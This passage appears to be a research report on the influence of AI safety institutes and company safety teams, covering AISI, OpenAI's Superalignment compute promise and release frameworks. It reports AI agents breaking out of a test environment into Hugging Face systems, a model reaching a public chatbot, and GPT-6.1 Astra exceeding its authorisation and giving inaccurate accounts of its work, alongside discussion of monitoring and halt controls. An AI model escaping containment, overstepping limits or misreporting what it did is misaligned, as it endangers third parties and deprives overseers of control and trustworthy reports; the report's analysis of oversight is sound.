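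The respondents said little about relationships directly. Mackenzie and colleagues noticed that an executive at a large technology company made some choices for the good of society, while an academic weighed projects by cost. They inferred that personal relationships "may be a key element" of influence, since you have to know people to know which reasons will move them. The respondents didn't report this themselves, but it is a sensible hypothesis.

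Some of the individual answers are more useful. The senator relied on interest groups to get through a wide range of issues, but asked each one who disagreed with it. Contact gave a group a chance to be believed, but he discounted its view if he later found a major objection it hadn't mentioned. A policy specialist at an AI research institute had informal dealings with superiors and still reported minimal influence. That is only one person's answer, but it suggests that access to superiors doesn't guarantee influence over them.

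The paper also seems to describe one event in two conflicting ways. A political scientist praised a two-day doctoral workshop at which everyone had read everyone else's papers, but the discussion section describes a meeting of policymakers about to start work on a policy. Mackenzie and colleagues call their report preliminary and say its findings may not generalise. They present the growing influence of informal methods as a hypothesis for others to test.

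### Cause or effect

A better test would be a group that gained access for reasons unrelated to its findings. The reorganisation of July 2026 comes fairly close. Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer on 20 July, had said little about his AI strategy, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. He abolished DSIT and gave the AI minister a seat at Cabinet. AISI moved to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. It seems to have moved because its department was abolished, not because Burnham had read and liked its work.

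AISI's contacts evidently didn't prevent the move. Hogarth, still its chair, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations, and Clifford called the decision "a big mistake", according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The move also put AISI next to a competitor for the prime minister's attention. Burnham created an AI Taskforce to promote growth and improve public services, and it was its chair, Lord Vallance, who would report to him directly.

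If access causes influence, Burnham should have used AISI's work more after the move, and by late November he did. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reported that at Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September he answered a question about AI risk in general terms and said that the minister's Cabinet seat had "lifted the level of the conversation" in government. On 30 November he read a parliamentary committee the conclusion of de Zoete and Burnikell's letter, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and a plan to seek a G20 agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency.

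Burnham had talked to the institute in the preceding days, repeated its conclusion in public and asked it to publish the letter, which is better evidence of influence than the letter alone. This probably counts as conceptual use. He said his concern that AI might soon improve itself without human direction came from those conversations, but also from talking to the heads of AI companies. Some of AISI's evidence came from the same companies. According to Inc. Russia, the letter drew on three years of the institute's research and on data from OpenAI and Anthropic, and acknowledged that many of the figures were the developers' own estimates.

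Showing that the letter changed a decision is much harder. De Zoete and Burnikell dated it 29 November, the day before the announcement, and governments don't usually design a Cabinet committee and a diplomatic programme overnight. Burnham may have decided what to do and then asked for a letter to lend the decision authority, which Boswell would call substantiating use. Earlier private advice from AISI could also have shaped the plan, with the letter only making that advice public.

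Events were also pushing Burnham in this direction. A cyberattack had forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline the week before, and he said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He called the speed at which AI had risen as an issue since July "unbelievable". He would probably have acted even if AISI had still been in a department, though he might have said less about loss of control and more about cyber defence. Drafts of the announcement from before his conversations with the institute would show whether they already covered loss of control.

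## What strengthens or weakens safety and ethics teams inside companies?

Burnham's dealings with AISI are publicly documented in speeches, a letter and an announcement. Much less is public about company safety teams, because companies make decisions in private. Most of what outsiders know about these teams comes from asking the people who work in them.

### What employees have told researchers

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of this kind. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They included peer-reviewed papers published by August 2025 that drew their evidence from people who work on AI in industry. The papers covered subjects including fairness, privacy, explainability and safety.

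In more than 120 of the 161 studies, researchers reported that companies gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. They reported this throughout the period from 2019 to 2025. Responsible AI teams were short of people because companies assigned their engineers to the main product. Product teams set the schedules and budgets, which often left time only for superficial tests. Senior managers often resisted employees who argued for work that would cost money or delay a launch. Startups supported responsible AI work even less than large companies did.

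Poor training held these teams back, as did their managers. Deng and colleagues count more than 120 papers in which even people assigned to responsible AI work lacked the training to do it well. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they had picked to argue that their model was fair. A report based on those results would have been of little use to a manager.

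The review also documents a trend in the opposite direction. Before 2023, fairness testing was usually one keen employee's project or a reaction to a public scandal. More recent studies describe dedicated jobs, such as responsible AI engineer and AI ethics specialist, routine in-house testing, and steering committees. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets. Most of these comparisons are between different groups of people interviewed at different times. A study by Vaast is more convincing because it covered the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they reported a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

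A team can weaken even as it grows if the rest of the AI staff grows faster. For example, if a company goes from two ethics specialists among 100 AI staff to six among 400 in three years, the team triples, but its share of the staff falls from 2% to 1.5%, and each specialist has more colleagues to keep up with. New job titles don't necessarily bring authority either. Deng and colleagues found that formal review boards for algorithms remained rare, and the existing ones often lacked clear authority or money.

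The evidence identifies obstacles better than it measures them. Researchers used interviews in 106 of the 161 studies, with an average of 27 participants, and ran controlled experiments in only two. An obstacle reported in three-quarters of the studies also does not necessarily affect three-quarters of companies. Employees will name obstacles when researchers ask about them, and few employees in any department think it has enough staff. But five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate a finding that reflects badly on technology companies.

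A bigger limitation for AI safety is that most of the studies concern older kinds of machine learning, such as systems that score loan applications. Deng and colleagues say researchers still need to study companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pace and the stakes may produce different problems.

### Arguments that win support

Practitioners in these studies described four ways to persuade managers to support their work:

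- reduce the effort it takes, for example with tools that fit the way developers already work;
- point to long-term profit and the company's reputation;
- show that customers are asking for it;
- point out that a law requires it, or soon will.

Adding safety work to a company's existing routines fits what DellaVigna and colleagues found in American cities, where evidence had the most effect when officials could add it to a routine they already had. This approach suits recommendations that cost the company little. A better testing tool will help a team check a model sooner, but it won't make a three-month delay less costly.

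The appeal to profit persuades managers to do what already serves the company, so it is least useful when safety and profit conflict. Practitioners in many of the studies warned that it tended to produce superficial compliance, and some researchers described companies that adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations. Customer demand is more concrete. In two of the studies, work on explaining how models reach their outputs gained support once managers could see that customers wanted it. But customers mostly ask for protection from harms they expect to suffer themselves.

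Regulation looks the most promising of the four because even managers who don't share the team's values want to avoid fines. Deng and colleagues found that companies had created roles and internal rules in anticipation of lathat nobody was yet enforcing. They also warn that companies can satisfy a vague law with paperwork. After American discrimination law led employers to set up new personnel procedures, courts often treated the procedures as evidence of good faith even where practice had barely changed. A law can therefore give a safety team money and staff without giving it much influence.

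In *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) studied what had worked to make companies prioritize responsible AI, while most research in this field has focused on the obstacles. They interviewed 16 people from 13 companies in the summer of 2023, and all 16 mentioned fear of bad press. Six said it helped to have a list of other companies' public failures ready. Good press mattered much less, although one participant's employer had tried to live up to an ethics award.

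Fear of the press can also backfire. A participant at a social media company said it was working on responsible AI but avoided publicly visible work in case journalists criticised the attempt. The arrival of generative AI had mixed effects. It made more people aware of the risks, but one participant said it mostly strengthened the urge to build products, giving the business side more momentum than the responsible AI side.

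These interviews suggest that a company team gets much of its strength from outside pressure. When a company changes after a scandal, it is hard to tell how much the team contributed, because the scandal might have brought about the change anyway. The same problem arises with governments after an incident.

### How a company can support ethics and change little

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) explain in more detail why friendly managers and published principles may have so little effect. They interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at talks and other events. They had approached more than 150 people, but many refused, often because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice.

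Ali and colleagues base their explanation on decoupling, an idea from the sociology of organisations that describes two kinds of gap. A company may publish a principle that has little to do with its staff's daily work, for example by promising fairness without testing for it. Or its staff may follow a policy without achieving its purpose, for example by running every fairness test while managers release the product unchanged regardless of the results. The second gap is harder for outsiders to detect because the company can truthfully say that it follows its policy. Ali and colleagues think AI ethics is especially prone to this second gap because its results are hard to measure and the demand for them comes largely from outside the company.

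In Ali and colleagues' account, the process starts when public criticism leads a company to publish principles and hire people to apply them. Most product teams are welcoming, but senior managers don't give the new staff the authority to require changes or the money to pay for them. The staff therefore have to persuade one product team at a time, which is why Ali and colleagues call them "ethics entrepreneurs". One interviewee, called Dave in the paper, would find out who had the most influence in a product team and make sure that person was in the room when he presented his results. The outcome of such work depends heavily on who is on the product team.

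Ethics staff then run into three barriers.

**Launch schedules.** Product managers control the time and money needed for a new dataset or a fairness test, and their own success depends on launching on time. Product teams often consulted the ethics staff after training a model, just before release, when a serious change would mean missing the deadline. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined at the design stage, because their suggestions could still shape the product without much extra time or money.

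Safety and ethics teams are weaker when their results are hard to measure, because companies judge teams by numbers such as revenue or monthly users. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restraining it, and he never saw evidence that strong. Engineers who wanted to help asked what score their model had to reach, such as 80% or 85%. The ethics staff often had no answer because neither the law nor research had set a threshold.

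**Constant reorganisation weakens these teams.** The same intern had three bosses in three months. People who lack formal authority rely on personal relationships, and a reorganisation can undo a year of building them. It also scatters the people who know what earlier staff tried.

Some staff got round the first two barriers by presenting every problem as a defect in the product. One interviewee rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and told them she was there to help them make a better product. This probably works, but only for problems that make the product worse, such as a speech recogniser failing for people with certain accents. It doesn't help when the right answer is to build no product, which several interviewees said was sometimes the case.

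The lack of formal authority also puts the risk on individuals. Dave started the ethics work at one company but left because he expected that he would have to tell a team to cancel a launch, and he had no protection if he did. Interviewees thought the pressure was worse for women and people from ethnic minorities, who were often the most committed to the work.

Ali and colleagues told participants that they were interested in barriers, so it isn't surprising that participants described them. The more persuasive evidence, though from tiny samples, came from people outside ethics work, who had no grievance about being ignored. A director at a large company said that he had never needed its fairness team and that fairness problems rarely arose there, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company's algorithms for racial bias. The researchers also asked ten product managers whether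 they had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six replied, and only one had.

A small minority of interviewees described a different arrangement, in which every product went through an impact assessment at the start and a committee reviewed sensitive uses. They mostly liked it, and several compared it with the privacy and security checks that developers already had to pass. The arrangement addresses the problem of late consultation and depends less on having a sympathetic product manager.

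Ali and colleagues also cite a survey of people who audit algorithms, by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in which 80% said they had made recommendations that the audited organisation didn't implement. It is easy to misread this as saying that organisations reject 80% of recommendations. Suppose each auditor had made ten recommendations over a career, and organisations adopted each one with a probability of 85%, independently of the others. The share of auditors with at least one failure would be

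1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80.

If each auditor had made only one recommendation, the same 80% would mean that organisations adopted a fifth of the recommendations. The survey therefore shows that many auditors have had advice rejected, but it gives little indication of how often organisations reject advice.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

Many of the people in these studies lacked senior backing, but OpenAI's Superalignment team had it from the start, along with a public promise of resources. OpenAI created the team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and hoped to solve the core technical problems in four years (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder, chief scientist and board member of OpenAI, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend).

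OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute here means time on expensive specialised chips, and a team that studies large models can do little without it. The promise set a total but no schedule. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, one of whom said that nobody had ever told the team which of several readings of the promise was right. In the table, the percentages are shares of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the last figure is what would remain after three years at 1% or 2%.

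| Reading of the promise | Each of the first three years | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | 20% |
| 5% every year | 5% | 5% |
| Most of it at the end | 1–2% | 14–17% |

All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never received anything close to 20%. Researchers could ask for more compute between OpenAI's quarterly budget reviews, but senior managers routinely turned this team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

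Four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it actually received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, according to a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026 and quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. The team believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

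A share of 1% to 2% looks very much like the first three years under the third reading, although the two percentages may have different bases, since OpenAI's total compute was probably growing. Under that reading, nothing was due until the fourth year, so it was almost impossible for OpenAI to break the promise before then, and it dissolved the team after ten months. If OpenAI had promised a set amount each quarter, the team could have shown within three months that it was not getting it.

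OpenAI has since described the promise differently. In July 2024 it told a group of senators that it would keep its promise to give 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over several years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). It added that it had always meant safety work across the company, rather than one team. The original announcement partly supports this, because it said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But it offered the compute for aligning superintelligence, and described the new team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer. If those efforts count towards the 20%, the promise was much smaller than it sounded.

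Most of the evidence against OpenAI comes from anonymous people who were close to the team and may have resented how it ended. Many also feared losing their jobs or company shares if they talked, which makes frivolous complaints less likely. Their accounts agree on the main point, and OpenAI could have rebutted them by publishing a figure.

### Senior leaders without control of resources

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's difficulties in getting compute began. In November 2023 Sutskever joined other board members in firing the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI's staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and took no further part in running the team. Five sources said the difficulties grew worse after this. Another said they had existed from the start.

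If the five are right, Sutskever's standing had helped the team, and the team lost that help through a dispute that wasn't about its research. If the sixth is right, even a cofounder with a seat on the board couldn't get what the company had publicly promised. Either way, other executives decided every quarter how much compute the team would get. Sutskever and Leike had to keep winning the same argument against colleagues whose work brought in revenue, much as Ali and colleagues' interviewees had to keep persuading product managers. A senior leader gives a team a better chance of winning that argument, but the team wouldn't have needed to argue if it had controlled a fixed share of the chips.

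A less damning explanation is that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, may have thought other research was a better use of scarce chips. After Leike left, they wrote that the company should put more weight on testing models under development, which Kahn contrasts with theoretical work on making future, more powerful models safe. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) notes that prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun considered the fear of extreme AI risk overblown, and on their view the refusals did little harm. This defends the decision to withhold the compute, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI publicly stood by its promise while its executives turned down the team's requests.

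Leike told The New Yorker that the promise was "a pretty effective retention tool" for OpenAI. This resembles what Boswell calls legitimising use, with employees as the audience. Researchers who worried about AI had a reason to stay as long as they believed that the company would fund their work. The executives who announced the promise may have meant it and still benefited from it.

When the team's leaders left in May 2024, OpenAI moved its remaining members, about 25 people, into other research groups. Holmes's *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* offered a counterview to the criticism that followed, while granting that critics had good reason to be sceptical. A reasonable argument for such a move is that safety researchers who work alongside model developers learn about problems sooner. Deng and colleagues recommend building responsible AI work into ordinary development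 for similar reasons. But a dispersed group has no budget of its own that anyone can compare with what the company promised, and no leader whose job is to ask for more resources.

### What resigning has achieved

Leike resigned days after Sutskever. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, until they reached a breaking point. He said publicly that safety had lost out to products and that his team had struggled to get compute.

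His departure didn't get the team its compute, because the team ceased to exist the same week. It may also have weakened the people who shared his concerns and stayed, since each resignation leaves one fewer person to argue their case at the next budget review. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left in April, told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. By August, he said, about 16 were left. He thought people had given up one by one, and that those who stayed were increasingly marginal. This is a former employee's estimate, and some of those who remained continued similar work on other teams.

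That May, after the resignations, OpenAI set up a committee to make recommendations on safety and security. In August it appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to the criticism, but it was also rebuilding its board after the November crisis and might have made both changes anyway.

The change to OpenAI's rules on criticism by former employees is a clearer success. The company had required departing staff to sign agreements saying they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised it. After the news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024, Kahn reports, Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, was embarrassed by it and was having the company's paperwork changed. In June OpenAI employees published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff warn regulators and the public about risks,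 which Senator Chuck Grassley cited when he wrote to OpenAI about its confidentiality agreements. BNN Bloomberg reported that by the end of July OpenAI had told the other senators it would not enforce its non-disparagement agreements, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other.

This is fairly strong evidence of influence, because OpenAI changed a specific rule soon after people revealed it, and its chief executive, Altman, made an embarrassing admission. He said a revision was in progress, so it is unclear how much would have changed without the publicity, but OpenAI had little reason to give up the agreements while they were secret.

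The employees probably succeeded on contracts but failed on compute because contracts were much easier to change. A company can rewrite an exit agreement at almost no cost, and any departing employee can check whether it has. The New Yorker valued the promised compute at potentially more than a billion dollars, and nobody outside OpenAI could see how the company was using its chips.

The former employees also got politicians to ask about the compute. The Decoder's *U.S. senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions* describes the senators' letter as a response to press reports, some of which relied on former staff. The senators asked what steps OpenAI was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if it wasn't doing so, what percentage it was dedicating. The resignations therefore helped put the promise on the political agenda and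 made OpenAI restate it in writing, though the restatement doesn't show that OpenAI provided the compute.

### When employers endorse a staff letter

Employees can also speak publicly without leaving, and sometimes their employers agree with them. In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from AI company staff. A company's endorsement makes it safer for employees to raise the subject at work and gives them something to quote if the company later does the opposite. Executives may already have held the same view, in which case the letter revealed their position without changing it.

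A company can endorse a letter without changing its training schedule, budget or release dates. OpenAI shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, two months later, but this is doubtful evidence that the letter changed the company's conduct, because the decision followed poor results in OpenAI's own safety tests. A commitment with an amount and a date would be more informative, because employees could tell whether the company had kept it without waiting four years.

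## Can company safety staff stop a release, or only advise against it?

Under AI companies' published rules, safety staff mostly advise and executives decide. OpenAI's executives apparently accepted such advice in September 2026, when the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra. To judge the staff's influence, we need to know what power the rules gave them and what else was pushing OpenAI towards the same decision.

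### Who tests, recommends and decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities that could cause severe harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

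The decision then goes through four stages:

- Researchers test the model against the thresholds.
- The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own senior staff, judges whether the safeguards are good enough. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it can recommend release, further testing or stronger protections.
- OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation.
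- The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership's decisions.

The advisory group therefore has no veto. OpenAI also didn't name the group's members when it published these rules, as the article *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* pointed out. That makes it harder for outsiders to find out whether the leadership ever overruled the group.

In August 2026 a dispute arose over who did OpenAI's testing, after the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety, according to an update to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Neither side disputes that senior staff in separate teams now handle separate risks. Constantin objected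 that no single team had an overview of all the risks any more. If OpenAI's reply is right, Jain has that overview, and the safety staff's influence over releases depends heavily on her standing with the executives.

OpenAI announced that same month that it would rewrite the framework, and by November it had described some new procedures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages: research, use by employees, and release to customers. A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the results, and the board committee may oversee them. OpenAI had already introduced a "blocking" test of the model's behaviour before employees could use GPT-6 Astra, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*.

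A compulsory review gives safety staff a stronger position than a right to object, because the model can't be released without approval and the people who want to release it have to produce the evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applies the same approach to training, calling for structured safety documentation before any large reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. In late September, OpenAI was still working on the framework that would make this a rule. Even with a compulsory review, executives still make the final decision if they can choose the reviewers or lower the standard for approval.

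Under the version of Anthropic's policy in force in 2025, the Responsible Scaling Officer had more than an advisory role, deciding jointly with the chief executive whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. But the officer was Jared Kaplan, a cofounder, so this gave ordinary researchers little extra authority. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework left the approval of safeguards to internal governance bodies and listed several councils as examples.

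### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

The companies could have scored much higher on governance, meaning who decides and who checks the decision, by copying one another. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 75%. Doing the same for risk analysis and evaluation would have earned only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow ways of dividing authority from older industries, while the science of measuring AI risk is still developing.

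Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail, scoring 75% on that criterion. Three other companies scored 25% for mentioning something similar, and the median was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say or a veto.

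These scores measure only the documents. A company with a vague framework may have a forceful head of safety whom the chief executive listens to, and a company with an excellent framework may ignore it. Still, in an argument with executives, a safety researcher who can point to a rule that requires a pause is in a better position than one whose company has promised only to consider one.

### Checks at board level

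Directors can hold powers that staff lack. Zico Kolter chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which Sam Altman left in 2024. OpenAI said then that the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release. The committee therefore has the authority to decide, rather than only advise, but its directors depend on the company for most of what they know about a model.

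Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can change who oversees the company, but it doesn't vote on individual models. As Anthropic set it up in 2023, its trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of the directors, rising over time to a majority. A sufficiently large majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023 shows that formal power over a company's leaders can fail when employees and investors oppose its use. The company's nonprofit board had full legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, and did so on 17 November, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Other investors pressed for his return.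 Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at some $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

The board could dismiss a chief executive, but it couldn't make anyone work for his replacement. Employees and investors effectively had a veto, although it wasn't written in any company document.

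A board may still be able to stop a release. A law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal found that worries about product safety had not caused it, so the staff who opposed it were not rejecting a safety finding. The directors also gave staff almost no reason to set aside their loyalty to Altman and the value of their shares. A committee that held back one model and published the test results would be asking employees to give up far less, and some of them would probably agree with it.

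### The pauses of August and September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Without monitoring, safety staff could not have stopped the breach, whatever authority they had.

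On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, a separate model still in development, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI could be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models for that reason. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that summer the company suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, put its largest planned training run on hold, and kept many Astra experiments paused until it could move them to more secure systems. The large run restarted on 28 August.

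OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. That is a large amount, though less than the fifth of all OpenAI's computing power that Constantin's phrase "a fifth of the machine" might suggest. A break-in seems to have influenced OpenAI far more than the Superalignment team's requests for computing power did.

The pauses were substantial but narrower than the framework seemed to require. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI was supposed to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, but it continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. It could argue that it only suspected in August that Astra was Critical, and that the safeguards were in place by 1 September, when it confirmed the rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced both the rating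 and the conclusion that the safeguards were good enough for release.

This may have been a reasonable judgement, but OpenAI could end the halt by writing the missing standard and judging itself to have met it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August, well before testing was complete, that OpenAI would eventually release the model. Safety staff therefore influenced when and how OpenAI released Astra, but had much less say over whether it did.

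The August changes also let staff stop work without waiting for the leadership. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

An incident on 20 September tested this arrangement. A research model that was supposed to be offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before the training run stopped, according to Mint. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the run continued for about two hours too long:

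150 minutes − 30 minutes = 120 minutes.

Perhaps the alert was not in the highest category, or staff paused part of the activity sooner. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported that OpenAI later built a control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. Speed had evidently been a problem, so staff with the authority to stop a run also need a control that works.

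After the September incident, OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models for 11 days. This probably set OpenAI back more than holding back one product would have, because it interrupted work on its next models. The suspension is good evidence that OpenAI will accept a setback for safety, but it shows little about what its safety staff can achieve on their own, because the company was responding to a model that had just got past its defences.

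### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test because OpenAI found the problem in its own evaluations before customers had the model. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not.

OpenAI had designed the model to handle harder tasks with less human help. In internal tests, it sometimes carried on without asking for permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had and hadn't done. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the tests showed more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done.

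Jain also described the new model as less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, which customers want from an agent. The same persistence seems to have made it more likely to push past a limit. Some people at OpenAI may have had a reasonable argument for releasing it, but neither Rai nor Mint reports who made the final decision or whether anyone opposed it.

OpenAI shelved the release but can still use the underlying model for further training, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), and later models may come from it. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun to release on 3 September, remained available, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The table's safety ratings for GPT-6.2 Astra come from InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

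| Model | What OpenAI reported about safety | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical for cyberattacks; respected limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol | Released, with the most advanced cyber functions restricted |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Overstepped its authorisation; more deceptive than its predecessor | Not released |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical for cyberattacks; High for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement | Released, with more monitoring and stricter filters |

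OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved, but it released two models rated Critical for their capabilities. Safeguards can limit what customers ask of a capable model, but they are less reassuring when the model itself ignores instructions. The "bar" that Jain mentioned also seems to have been partly a matter of judgement, whereas OpenAI had published a definition of the cyber thresholds. In this case, OpenAI's safety staff may have had more influence because executives trusted their judgement than because of the company's best-known written rule.

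Several things besides the staff's findings could explain the decision, and the summer's incidents are the most plausible. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had interacted improperly with services of the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to s2pmag's *OpenAI abandonne GPT-6.1 Astra*, and an experimental model had got into an Australian health database. If OpenAI had gone on to sell a model it knew was prone to exceeding its authority, the next incident would have been very hard to defend.

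But the incidents alone can't explain the decision, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months after the attack on Hugging Face. It had built a test, based on that attack, of whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to in 56% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra had better test results than the model OpenAI held back, and both decisions came after the summer's worst incident. We would expect this if test results influenced the decisions. The comparison is imperfect, because the September incident fell between the two decisions and the published results for the two models cover different tests.

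OpenAI was also under scrutiny from regulators and politicians. It signed the White House accord on outside assessment of safety controls the day after it confirmed the decision. In November, California sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. The suit came too late to explain the decision, but OpenAI could have anticipated legal trouble of this kind. Holding back a product also makes a company look responsible, and Boswell would call using the findings for that purpose a legitimising use. OpenAI may have acted on the test results and also benefited from looking responsible.

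Scrapping the release cost OpenAI little, and this is the main limit on what we can learn from the case. If GPT-6.1 Astra had come out in October, its successor would have replaced it 17 to 47 days later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was meanwhile raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so the episode evidently didn't deter investors. A model that misreports its own work is also a poor product for businesses, so a product manager with no interest in AI safety might have delayed it as well.

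The safety staff probably had influence here. OpenAI could have gone ahead with its planned release, and without the staff's tests it might not have known how this model behaved. The incidents probably made executives much more willing to listen. We still don't know whether they would accept the same advice about a model with no replacement on the way and a competitor about to overtake them. The internal messages from the week of the decision would help, especially if they showed that product managers argued for release and lost.

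### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

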